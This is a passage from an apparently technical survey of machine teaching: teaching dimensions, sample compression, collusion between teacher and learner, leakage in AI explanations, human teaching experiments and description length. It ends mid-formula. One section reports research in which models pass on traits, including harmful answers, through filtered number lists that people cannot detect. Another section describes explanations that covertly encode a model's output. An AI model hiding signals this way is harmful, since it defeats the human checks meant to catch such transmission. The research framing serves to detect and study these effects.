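The recursive teaching dimension stays much closer to the VC dimension than the ordinary teaching dimension does. Doliwa and colleagues proved that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension for several broad families of classes. In one such family, for any two functions in a class, the function that accepts only the inputs they both accept is also in the class. Boxes are an example, since the overlap of two boxes is also a box.

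In other classes, the recursive teaching dimension can be larger than the VC dimension. Doliwa and colleagues present a class, discovered by Manfred Warmuth, with ten functions on five inputs. No three of the inputs take all eight combinations of outputs, so the VC dimension is 2. Any two labelled examples that fit one of the functions also fit another, so every function needs at least three examples, and the recursive teaching dimension is 3. No smaller class has a recursive teaching dimension larger than its VC dimension. Joining *n* copies of Warmuth's class gives a class with a VC dimension of 2*n* and a recursive teaching dimension of 3*n*, so the gap grows without limit as *n* increases, but the ratio stays at 3/2.

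Nobody has found a ratio above 5/3, according to Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*. They proved that for any finite class of VC dimension *d*,

RTD ≤ 39.3752*d*² − 3.6330*d*

Earlier bounds grew exponentially with *d*. The main step shows that every such class contains a function with a small teaching set. Hu and colleagues choose a batch of labelled inputs that leaves as few functions as possible, but at least one. If the remaining functions still varied a great deal on some small group of inputs, swapping that group into the batch would have left even fewer, which contradicts the choice of batch. The remaining functions are therefore simpler than the original class. Repeating this takes a number of rounds proportional to *d*, and each batch has a size at most proportional to *d*, so the total number of labelled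 inputs grows with *d*². Once the teacher sets aside the function with the small teaching set, the same argument applies to the rest of the class.

The constants in the formula are loose. For *d* = 2 it gives an upper limit of about 150 examples, but Hu and colleagues report that the true maximum is between 3 and 6. They leave open whether a bound proportional to *d* holds in general.

No-clash teaching never needs more examples than recursive teaching. It may also never need more than the VC dimension, but Khazaliya and Kuske still listed that as an open question in October 2026. Liu and Li announced a proof in March 2026, in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, but their Lemma 2 would also imply that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, and Warmuth's class is a counterexample to that.

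Khazaliya and Kuske settled the question for sets made up of a point and its neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples are always enough to teach such a set, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete even for these networks.

### Sample compression

A related problem is shortening an existing list of examples. In a sample compression scheme, a compressor receives a list of labelled examples and passes on a few of them, sometimes with a short string of bits. A reconstructor sees only what the compressor passes on and must produce a function that fits the entire original list.

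Floyd and Warmuth illustrate this with rectangles. The compressor keeps the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive examples, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. It contains all the other positive examples, and it excludes the negative ones because it lies inside the true rectangle.

A teacher can choose any input, but a compressor can only choose from the list it was given. To teach the loan rule, a teacher needs two approved applicants who differ in all seven irrelevant features, and a list of past decisions may contain no such pair. The compressor might then have to keep up to seven approved applicants before the only features they all share are those shared by every approved applicant on the list. But the reconstructor only has to be right about the applicants on the list.

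Compression also gives a reason to trust the reconstructed function on new inputs. The reconstructor never saw the discarded examples, so they work like a test that its function has passed. A long list has few small subsets, so it is unlikely that any of them would produce a bad function that passed by luck. Littlestone and Warmuth turned this argument into a proof in 1986.

Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension *d* has a scheme that keeps a number of examples proportional to *d*. Until November 2026, the best general bound that did not depend on the length of the list was exponential in *d*. Cai, Gupta and colleagues then proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (2026) that O(*d*² log² *d*) examples and O(*d* log² *d*) extra bits are enough for every class, though the original conjecture remains open. A system of AI agents running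 on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model found the proof without hints, for about $344.

In this scheme, the compressor and reconstructor agree beforehand on an order for all the functions in the class. Most of the examples the compressor keeps serve only to divide the class into groups, and their labels aren't used. Functions are in the same group if they agree on the inputs of all these examples, and the first function in each group, by the agreed order, becomes its representative. The reconstructor uses the remaining O(*d* log *d*) examples, with their labels, to determine how much weight to give each representative. A weighted vote of the representatives then reproduces every label on the original list.

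Cai and colleagues point out that the compression scheme resembles recursive and no-clash teaching, where the learner also uses a few examples to pick a function according to a fixed convention. However, recursive teaching derives its order from the class, while the compression scheme works with any order. In compression theory, the two sides may agree on anything in advance.

### When examples become a code

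A theory of teaching has to limit such agreements. Otherwise the teacher and learner could collude by numbering all the functions and inputs, so that sending input 7 tells the learner the function is number 7. Zilles and colleagues note that theorists have no generally accepted definition of collusion.

Goldman and Mathias proposed the most widely used condition in 1996. The teacher must choose examples that are true of the target, and the learner must identify the target from those examples, even if more true examples are added. The learner therefore cannot rely on the teacher having left out a true example.

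The numbering trick usually fails this condition. Suppose the 1,024 rules under which the bank requires some set of features are numbered, and so are the 1,024 possible applicants. Rule 7 is the loan rule, and applicant 7 has none of the ten features. Rule 12 requires all ten features, and applicant 12 has only a car. Both rules refuse both applicants. To convey rule 7, the teacher sends "applicant 7, refused". If someone adds the true example "applicant 12, refused", the learner has the same two examples it could have received for rule 12, where the teacher sends "applicant 12, refused" and someone adds "applicant 7, refused". The learner would have to infer rule 7 in one case and rule 12 in the other from the same examples.

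A numbering does meet the condition if it gives each rule the same number as the applicant who has exactly the features the rule requires. With this numbering, additional true examples cannot mislead a learner that adopts the most specific rule that fits. The condition therefore permits some agreements between teacher and learner, as long as they still work when the learner sees more evidence.

The same reasoning explains why no-clash teaching is the most efficient method the condition allows. If two functions clash, their combined examples fit both, so the learner cannot answer correctly for each. A learner that succeeds always exists when no two functions clash.

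Yet the no-clash lessons for the five policies still look like a code. R− stands for "nobody" and S− for "retirees only", but the teacher could just as well swap the roles of students and retirees, so that S− stands for "nobody" and R− for "students only". A learner that knows only the five policies cannot tell which of the two assignments the teacher is using.

Zilles and colleagues proposed a different standard, under which a lesson must not depend on how anyone names or orders the inputs and functions. The one-example lessons fail this standard, because swapping students and retirees leaves the set of policies unchanged but changes the example for "nobody".

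The two standards also conflict in the other direction. For example, a bank might sort applicants into three credit bands and approve everyone at or above some cutoff. The ordinary teaching set for "middle and high" is a refusal in the low band and an approval in the middle band. Under Zilles and colleagues' method, the teacher can give the refusal alone, because it appears in no other rule's smallest teaching set. By the same logic, an approval in the high band is enough for "high only". Teacher and learner can each work this out without prior agreement. But both examples fit both rules, so a learner that sees them together cannot tell which rule the teacher meant, and the method fails Goldman and Mathias's condition.

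Goldman and Mathias's condition is the more useful one for judging explanations because a tester can imitate it. If a learner's predictions become much less accurate when the tester adds true information or rewords the material without changing its meaning, the learner was probably relying on a code. The check can miss a code, since no-clash lessons would pass it.

### Explanations that give away the answer

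An explanation can leak the model's output openly, as in "The bank refused her because she missed a payment". A program that writes explanations could also leak the output covertly, for instance by listing an applicant's income first whenever the model approves and her debt first whenever it refuses. Every statement would be true, and a learner trained on enough of these explanations would predict perfectly without knowing which features matter. Shuffling the statements would expose this code but would not affect open leakage.

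One remedy is to withhold explanations at test time, as Hase and Bansal did with people and Pruthi and colleagues did with trained networks. This works as long as whoever writes the explanations does not know the test inputs. Otherwise, an explanation of a past decision could contain the answer to a future one, so the tester should choose the test inputs after the explanations are final. A drawback of this remedy is that an explanation gets no credit if it accurately describes a single decision but does not help the learner predict others.

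The other remedy keeps the explanation next to the test input and scores leaking and non-leaking cases separately. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, with a language model as the learner. For every test input, the learner makes one prediction from the input and the explanation together, one from the input alone and one from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone leads to the correct prediction, the case counts as leaking. The score is the plain average of the simulation gains in the two groups:

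LAS = ½ (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose that explanations leak the answer in 80 of 100 cases. They raise accuracy from 60% to 95% on those cases and lower it from 60% to 55% on the other 20. The ordinary simulation gain is 27 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The separate gains of +35 and −5 show that the explanations helped only where they leaked the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues applied the score to commonsense questions and to judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Explanations generated by one of their methods scored about as well as explanations written by people.

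The division into two groups is rough. A learner that knows only that the bank refuses most applicants would guess "refuse" when given a blank explanation and be right 87.5% of the time, so the method would count those blanks as leaking. The method can also count good reasons as leaking. "She missed a payment" does not mention the decision, but a learner that has understood the loan rule can deduce the refusal from it, which is what an explanation is for. The two separate gains are therefore more informative than their average, and a low score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is bad.

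### Subliminal learning

Both remedies concern answers that a learner could read in the explanation. Language models can also acquire traits from material in which people find no trace of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every response that was not a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

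Harmful traits also spread this way. In another experiment, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had begun to give harmful answers after training on insecure code. The researchers again kept only lists of numbers, and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Students trained on these lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with below 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

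Training on the same numbers generally had no effect on a student built on a different model from the teacher's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, but they reportedly began from the same weights. Putting the number lists in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, also had no effect, which suggests that the lists do not contain a hidden message about owls that a capable reader could decipher.

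Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why shared starting weights matter. The idea is easiest to see when the student minimises squared error. Let both models start from weights *θ*, and let the teacher's training move it to *θ* + *ε*Δ, where *ε* is small. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *εJ*Δ, and a small training step towards them moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's own change is

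Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In a test with small image networks, the teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and also had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified more than half of real handwritten digits correctly, although it had not been trained on digits or digit labels.

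In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the effect mainly to a small share of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Most of the effect disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training. Paraphrasing the prompts was also usually enough to suppress it.

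The shared starting weights have the same effect as the agreed numbering in the collusion example, even though nobody agreed on anything. This matters when the learner in a test of explanations is a copy of the target model or a closely related model. Training on the explanations might then improve its predictions in a way that wouldn't work for people or unrelated models. Withholding explanations at test time would not prevent this, because training has already changed the learner's weights. A tester can check for this effect by repeating the measurement with a learner built on a different model. If the gain disappears, the original gain is poor evidence that the explanations would teach anyone else.

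## Pedagogical sampling: how people teach and learn from chosen examples

Theories of cooperative teaching usually assume that the teacher and learner share the same ranking or assignment in advance. Psychologists have instead studied how two people might reach a shared interpretation of examples by reasoning about each other, and how often they succeed. In this process, which they call pedagogical sampling, the teacher chooses examples to lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner interprets them as chosen for that purpose.

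### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, give the standard model. Their learner has degrees of belief instead of a version space. It starts with a prior probability P(*h*) for each hypothesis *h* and updates it after seeing data *d*, which may be one example or several. Two equations describe the pair:

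T(*d* | *h*) ∝ L(*h* | *d*)ᵅ

L(*h* | *d*) = T(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ T(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′), with the sum over all hypotheses *h*′

T is the probability that a teacher with *h* in mind shows *d*, and L is the learner's belief in *h* after seeing *d*. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would give the learner a strong belief in *h*, and α sets how strongly she favours them. When α is zero, she picks at random among true examples, and as α grows, she increasingly shows only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, so that she picks examples in direct proportion to the belief they would produce. They regard this as safer, because always showing the single best example makes sense only if the teacher knows the learner's beliefs exactly. The second equation is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, but it uses the teacher's way of choosing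 examples where most models of learning assume random sampling.

Each equation depends on the other's result, so the calculation is iterative. It starts with a learner who assumes nothing about the teacher, works out what a teacher would show that learner, then works out what a learner who expected such a teacher would conclude, and repeats until the values stop changing. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions resemble the result, not that people carry out these steps in their heads.

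Suppose a teacher has one of two equally likely concepts in mind, {1} or {1, 2}, and shows the learner one member of it, "1". Both concepts contain 1, so a learner who only checks consistency gives {1} a probability of 1/2.

In the first round, a teacher with {1} in mind can show only "1". A teacher with {1, 2} in mind can show "1", which would lead the learner to assign her concept probability 1/2, or "2", which would raise that to 1. She chooses each example in proportion to the probability it would give her concept, so she shows "1" with probability 1/3. A learner who expects this and sees "1" assigns {1} probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. In the second round, "1" would give {1, 2} a probability of only 1/4, so the teacher shows it with probability 1/5, and the learner's probability for {1} rises to 5/6.

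| Round | Chance that a teacher of {1, 2} shows "1" | Learner's belief in {1} after seeing "1" |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | – | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 7/8 |
| *n* | 1/(2*n* + 1) | (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2) |

The belief tends to 1, but slowly. After ten rounds it is 21/22, or about 95%. In the limit, the teacher always shows "1" for {1} and "2" for {1, 2}. This is a no-clash assignment because "2" does not fit {1}. The teacher and learner reach it without agreeing on anything beforehand.

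The rounds do not always lead to such an assignment. With the concepts {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every number belongs to two concepts, so any example leaves the learner with a probability of 1/2 for each of those two, and further rounds change nothing. The learner could identify the concept from one example if "1" stood for {1, 2}, "2" for {2, 3} and "3" for {1, 3}, and this convention also satisfies both equations. But it is an arbitrary code, like the one-example lessons for the five bank policies, because the teacher could just as well assign the numbers differently. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations usually have several solutions, and they select one by starting from random sampling, which excludes the arbitrary codes in this example.

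### Teaching games

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on people who played teacher or learner without a partner. In one game, 18 students saw rectangles on a board and picked two points for each to help someone else infer its position and size. The model predicts that they will favor the corners for points inside a rectangle and the nearest of three surrounding bands for points outside it. After adjustment for area, the students placed 87% of their inside points in the corners and 97% of their outside points in the nearest band.

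These 18 students and 26 others then acted as learners, knowing that a teacher had chosen the points they saw. When both points lay inside the rectangle, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. A comparison group of 29 students, who picked points themselves and found out whether each was inside, showed no such tendency. Two teacher-chosen points thus led to a fairly definite guess, whereas a learner who only eliminates rectangles needs six points to be certain.

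A second game separates the examples from the learner's belief about where they came from. Shafto and colleagues gave 28 students 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and asked them to choose three to teach someone the range of lengths. Nearly half chose a short, a medium and a long line, whereas random draws would mostly have produced medium lines.

Another 84 people saw three cards and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw cards that a teacher had chosen and others saw random cards. Within each group, some were told that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that they were random. For both kinds of cards, people inferred a narrower category when they believed that a teacher had chosen them. People who saw random cards but believed that a teacher had chosen them inferred the narrowest category. If they took the shortest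 and longest lines as the limits of the category, as the model assumes, they were relying on lengths that had been drawn at random.

In the remaining game, 86 students worked with three variables, some of which could switch others on. Thirty of them taught by choosing two variables to activate, and their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners saw some ambiguous evidence. For example, someone activates the same variable twice, and both times the other two come on. That variable might cause both others directly, or it might cause one that causes the other. A teacher with a chain in mind would have activated the middle variable on her second turn. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the evidence drew this inference and favoured the explanation with direct causes.

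Not all learners reasoned as fully as the theory assumes. In the causal game, students who had taught first showed all four effects that Shafto and colleagues predicted for learners, while those who had not taught showed only two. Shafto and colleagues suggest that learners who have taught can remember which examples suit which concept, so they have less to work out. If so, someone who has never had to explain an AI model may learn less from an explainer's choice of examples than the theory predicts.

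### What children infer from a single demonstration

A learner can also draw conclusions from what the teacher did not show. Suppose a toy squeaks and has a 1/2 chance of also lighting up, and a teacher can demonstrate one function or both. If she demonstrates only the squeak, a learner who only checks which possibilities fit the demonstration gives "only squeaks" a probability of 1/2. The same rounds of reasoning raise this to 5/6 and then 13/14, because a helpful teacher would probably have shown the light if there were one.

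In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this inference on 85 preschool children at a science museum. They built a toy from plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and contained a mirror that reversed the child's face. An adult demonstrated the squeak in one of three ways or not at all, then left the child to play.

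| What the child saw | Children | Seconds of play | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adult taught the squeak | 25 | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| The adult taught the squeak, then broke off | 20 | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| The adult set off the squeak as if by accident | 20 | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children who received the full lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. In the most informative comparison (second row), the adult said and did the same things as in the full lesson, then announced that she had forgotten to write something down and had to leave. These children had another explanation for why she showed them only one function, and they kept exploring.

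In a follow-up with 64 children, the children found an average of 0.50 other functions when the adult taught them the squeak directly, 0.75 when she taught it to another child nearby, 1.31 when she taught it to their parent, and 1.00 when she made the toy squeak for her own enjoyment. A lesson to another child had nearly the same effect as a direct one. Bonawitz and colleagues reason that children can expect another child to know about as much as they do, so a teacher would show both the same things. A parent may know more or less, so children can infer little from what the teacher leaves out when teaching the parent. The researchers concede that children may instead have paid less attention when the adult taught a parent.

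The effect may depend on the setting. When Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) adapted the toy task for use online, it did not prompt the expected reasoning about teaching.

### Clear cases before borderline ones

The students who marked the corners of rectangles chose examples much as the theory of teaching sets recommends, but Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, found people who did the opposite. In the study, 31 people arranged photographs of objects along a ruler by how easily a person could pick each one up with one hand, and labeled each "graspable" or "not graspable". They then taught the distinction to a humanlike robot by holding up cards, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing, but the participants did not know this.

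This is a threshold rule, so the smallest teaching set consists of the two objects on either side of the boundary, but nobody started with those. Twenty people started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. On average, they used about eight cards. Fourteen began with examples of both kinds and generally worked inwards from the extremes. Curriculum learning, a method of training that goes from easy examples to hard ones, recommends this order. Another fourteen mostly worked along the row from one end, and three showed only graspable objects.

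Khan and colleagues explain the inward strategy by supposing that the teacher is unsure which features the learner will notice. In their model each object has *d* features with values from 0 to 1, and only one of them matters, with a cutoff at 1/2. The learner picks at random among all single-feature cutoffs that fit the examples. Suppose the teacher shows a positive example with value *a* on the relevant feature and a negative one with value *b*. Let *c* be the total width of the ranges of cutoffs on the other features that still fit, which averages (*d* − 1)/3 after two examples. The learner's expected error is then

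[(½ − *b*)² + (*a* − ½)² + *c*] / [2(*a* − *b* + *c*)]

With ten features, *c* is about 3. If the teacher shows two borderline objects, hardly any cutoffs remain on the relevant feature, so the learner almost certainly picks an irrelevant feature and is wrong half the time. If she shows the two extremes, the learner has a one-in-four chance of picking the relevant feature and is wrong about 44% of the time. The best choice for *a* is 0.94, close to the extreme. Further examples soon rule out most cutoffs on the irrelevant features, so by the fourth pair the best values are about 0.61 and 0.39. With only one feature, the teacher should start at the boundary.

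Khan and colleagues devised this account after seeing the results, and it does not explain why some people went along the row. It does fit the contrast with the rectangle game, where a point on a board has no distracting features. The goals also differ, because a teaching set has to remove all doubt, whereas this model measures how well the learner predicts after each pair. Two nearly identical loan applicants, one approved and one refused, are therefore useful mainly to a learner who already knows which feature to look at.

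Shafto and colleagues could also reproduce the results of an earlier experiment, in which teachers avoided examples near the boundary, by assuming that the learner has trouble telling similar examples apart. But if different assumptions about the learner can justify either clear or borderline examples, a good match with teachers' choices only weakly supports the theory unless researchers fix those assumptions in advance.

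### Teachers who misjudge the learner

All these models assume that the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner is considering. In the first worked case, a teacher who wants to convey {1, 2} shows "2" and expects the learner to be certain of {1, 2}, because "2" rules out {1}. But if the learner also considers {2} possible, it reasons that a teacher with {2} in mind had to show "2", whereas one with {1, 2} in mind could just as easily have shown "1". It therefore gives the wrong concept, {2}, a probability of 2/3, even though the example was true and well chosen for the learner the teacher imagined.

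Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, observed a failure of this kind. They told 20 people that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on top of it, regardless of the other three blocks. Each person then chose examples to teach someone who knew nothing about the machine. Three examples would be enough for a learner who already knew that the machine required some set of blocks. The teachers gave 8.2 on average and rated their confidence that a learner would understand at 6.05 out of 7.

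Ten learners studied each teacher's examples and predicted the machine's state for all 31 combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The others were right 70.6% of the time. Aboody and colleagues describe this as above chance, but always answering "off" would have scored 74%, because the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations. By that baseline, half of the learners gained nothing from the lessons, even though their teachers were very confident in the lessons.

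Part of the reason is that 45 of the learners were considering the wrong kind of rule, as their own explanations showed. Some thought, for example, that the distance between the blocks mattered or that the blocks' letters had to spell an English word. Aboody and colleagues also ran the teachers' examples through the pedagogical model and found that the examples worked better when the model considered fewer rules. When it considered only 30 simple rules about one or two blocks, it identified the right one from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When it considered 120 rules, including some that mixed "and" with "or", it succeeded for only five.

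In a second experiment, 200 new learners first saw how two similar machines worked, which suggested that only the combination of blocks mattered. They then did better with the same examples. Telling them in one sentence what kind of rule to expect might have had a similar effect.

Teachers can correct some of these errors when learners respond. Chen, Palacci and colleagues ran two online experiments with 312 adults in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching* (2024). Teachers chose examples to suit the learner's background knowledge and adjusted them after feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples did not meet their needs. Brain imaging also suggests that teachers keep track of what a learner believes. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs* (2023), activity in teachers' brain regions specialised for social information tracked the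 learner's belief in the correct answer.

*Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) tests this skill with AdapT. A simulated or human student starts with a misconception that the teacher doesn't know about. The teacher presents examples one at a time and sees the student's predictions, so a teacher who works out the misconception can teach more efficiently. The Aboody teachers couldn't adapt to their students in this way, and neither can a program that gives every user the same fixed explanation.

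Feedback may not be enough if teacher and learner represent the material differently. *Representational Alignment* (2024) found, in simulations and in experiments with machine teachers and human students, that students' performance depended on how similarly teacher and student represented the material as well as on the teacher's expertise, so a more accurate model is not always the better teacher. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) found in *Show or Tell?* that demonstrations lose less of their effectiveness than verbal explanations when teacher and learner do not perceive the same things.

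### What an explanation leaves out

People may treat an explanation of an AI model as a lesson even if a program selected its contents by some other rule. In the loan example, suppose a program selects only the requirement with the greatest weight and outputs "the bank requires a steady income". The statement is true, but a recipient who expects a helpful explainer to mention everything important will conclude that income is all that matters.

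| Requirements named, all of them true | Accuracy if the recipient takes the list as complete | Simulation gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (the recipient always predicts refusal) | 87.5% | – |
| Steady income | 62.5% | −25 points |
| Steady income, no missed payments | 87.5% | 0 |
| Steady income, no missed payments, low debt | 100% | +12.5 points |

The inference causes all of the harm. A recipient who knew that the list might be incomplete could keep predicting refusal for everyone and stay at 87.5%. A tester who compared each statement with the bank's model would find nothing wrong with any of these explanations. Simulation gain reveals the problem because it depends on what recipients conclude as well as on what the explanation states.

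The experiments on people suggest that such mistakes are likely. In the line-length game, people drew their narrowest conclusions when the cards were random but they believed a teacher had chosen them. The children whose lesson broke off explored more once they had a reason to think the demonstration was incomplete. To help prevent these mistakes, an explanation could likewise state how the program selected what to include and whether other features also count. The lessons that children overheard point to a related risk. Engineers who write for other engineers leave out what their colleagues already know, and an outsider may conclude from the omissions that nothing else matters.

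### The learner that every method assumes

This model is hard to use for choosing explanations because it requires the recipient's hypotheses and prior beliefs, which nobody knows exactly. The teachers in the Aboody study show how badly a lesson can go when the teacher gets these wrong, and a program that explains an AI model to thousands of strangers is in a weaker position to judge them than a person teaching one.

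Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, accept that an inaccurate picture of the learner leads to confusing explanations. Their reply is that every method of explaining AI models contains such a picture, whether or not its designers spell it out. They describe explanation methods in terms of Bayesian teaching, which selects an explanation *x* of a fact Θ about the target model by

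P(*x* | Θ) ∝ L(Θ | *x*) P(*x*)

Here L is how strongly the assumed learner would believe Θ after seeing *x*, and P(*x*) can favour explanations that are short or easy to produce. As Yang and Shafto (2017) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, this is a one-step approximation of the mutual reasoning in the earlier model. The teacher considers how the learner will react to *x*, but the learner does not consider why the teacher chose it.

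Yang and colleagues identify the learner that several popular explanation methods assume. RISE explains an image classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that affected it. It finds these pixels by hiding parts of the image and running the classifier on what remains, so the learner it assumes is the classifier itself. LIME approximates a model's behaviour near one input with a weighted sum of features. It chooses the weights as if the recipient could use them all, but its designers showed people only the features with positive weights. A person who takes those as the complete list will miss any feature that counted against the decision.

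The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks another method avoids the problem, but an explainer cannot use it to work out what a given recipient believes. It is useful in practice because researchers can test an explicit assumption about the learner against real people, and replace it if those people's predictions do not match. They may need more than one replacement, since a loan applicant and a bank's auditor probably start with different hypotheses.

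## Description length: counting the cost of an explanation in bits

A teacher can write a list of feature names, a set of past decisions or a paragraph of reasons as a string of zeros and ones. Counting bits therefore makes it possible to compare how much each teaches for its length, which counting examples cannot do for such different kinds of material. The number of bits depends on the code, which the teacher and learner must agree on beforehand, just as the number of examples needed depends on the learner's hypothesis class.

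### A rule and its exceptions

Minimum description length (MDL), a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, favours the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Its simplest form is the two-part code. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob, who already has the inputs and needs the outputs. Alice sends a rule *h* and then whatever Bob needs to correct its predictions. She picks the rule that minimises the total:

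L(*h*) + L(outputs | *h*)

A good code uses about −log₂ *p* bits to encode something with probability *p*. Naming one of *N* equally likely rules therefore takes log₂ *N* bits.

Suppose Bob needs all 1,024 decisions of the loan model with 20 exceptions.

| What Alice sends | Bits |
|---|---|
| *Without a rule:* every decision, one bit each | 1,024 |
| *With a rule:* which of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules comes closest | 16 |
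| How many exceptions there are, from 0 to 1,024 | 10 |
| Which 20 applicants are the exceptions | 139 |
| *Total with a rule* | 165 |

For the exceptions, Alice can use a method from *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*. She and Bob list every possible set of 20 applicants in a fixed order, and she sends the correct set's position in the list, which takes log₂ C(1,024, 20) bits. Describing the exceptions takes 149 bits, about nine-tenths of the message, but raises a learner's accuracy by only two points, from 98.0% to 100%.

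A different code would change these figures. If Bob knows that the bank requires exactly three of the ten features, the rule takes only log₂ 120, or about 7 bits. Alice and Bob could also rank the rules and give the early ones shorter names. Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (2004) includes a code that uses about 2 log₂ *k* + 1 bits for the number *k*. The fourth rule on the list would then take 5 bits and the last about 33. No code can shorten some names without lengthening others, so whether a rule counts as simple depends on the code.

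Examples can also be measured in bits. Describing an applicant takes 10 bits and the decision takes one more, so a labelled example takes 11. The five examples that single out the loan rule take 55 bits, and the two approvals that are enough for a learner who prefers the most specific rule take 22. Naming the rule takes fewer bits than either set of examples.

Examples also use more bits than necessary to convey the exceptions. Twenty labelled examples take 220 bits, but 20 of those bits encode decisions that Bob can work out once he knows these applicants are exceptions. Another 61 bits encode the order of the list, which doesn't matter. Removing both sets of bits leaves 139.

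### Teaching size

Every loan example has the same length, so a smaller number of examples always means fewer bits. This is not true of language models, whose input may be a word or a whole book. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, therefore measure a set of examples by its total length. If δ(*S*) is the number of bits needed to write down the set *S*, the teaching size of a function *f* is

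TS(*f*) = min { δ(*S*) : from *S*, the learner finds a program that computes *f* }

Their learner tries programs in order of length and returns the first that reproduces every example within a time limit. It can learn any of infinitely many programs from a single example. The teacher shows that the empty input produces some long string, and the learner finds the shortest program that prints it. These programs all have a teaching dimension of 1 because each needs only one example, but that example can be a million digits long.

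Telle and colleagues tested the idea in P3, a language with seven instructions whose programs turn one string of zeros and ones into another. For one P3 program, teaching with fewer examples takes more symbols. The teacher can convey the program with one example of nine symbols, in which 0000 becomes 10001. She can also use two examples with four symbols in total, in which the empty string becomes 01 and the string 1 stays the same.

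In the main experiment, the teacher went through 17,252 example sets of up to seven symbols, starting with the smallest, and recorded which program the learner found from each. This produced 5,062 different programs. The smallest teaching set had one example for 663 of them, two for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147. In a second experiment, the teacher could use only one example, of up to nine symbols. The learner then found 3,227 programs, which were generally longer, and many had the required output written into them. Programs taught with as few symbols as possible were thus more general than those taught with as few examples as possible, which tended to fit a single case.

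Telle and colleagues then measured programs and examples in bits. A P3 instruction takes log₂ 7 bits, or about 2.8, and they wrote the examples in an efficient standard code. When the learner could find a program from at most 15 bits of examples, the examples were almost always shorter than the program. Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2023), in *When Redundancy Matters*, found the same tendency with another teaching method.

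The 15-bit limit favours this result because it excludes every program that needs longer examples. The program that copies its input has four instructions, or 11 bits, but it is excluded because its smallest teaching set, which shows that 010 produces 010, takes 16 bits. Another program, which moves the first symbol of a string to the end, takes 31 bits. The two examples that Telle and colleagues suggest for it take 38, though a shorter set may exist. The experiment therefore shows that many long programs have short teaching sets, but not that examples are usually shorter than the programs they teach.

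### Where the missing bits come from

Fifteen bits of examples can convey a 30-bit program because the learner searches through programs in an order that favors short ones. The examples only have to eliminate the programs that come earlier in that order, and the learner outputs the first one that remains. In the experiments of Ferri and colleagues, the learner searched as far as the first 1.9 billion programs for example sets of up to six symbols. A person can't make up for missing bits by searching on this scale, as a computer can.

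P3 programs are also longer than needed to tell them apart, because many strings of instructions print nothing or do the same as a shorter one. If the teacher and learner shared a numbered list of the 5,062 programs from the main experiment, 13 bits would be enough to identify any of them.

Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Conditional Teaching Size*, proved a limit on the saving. If K(*f*) is the length of the shortest program for *f*, then, with a suitable time limit,

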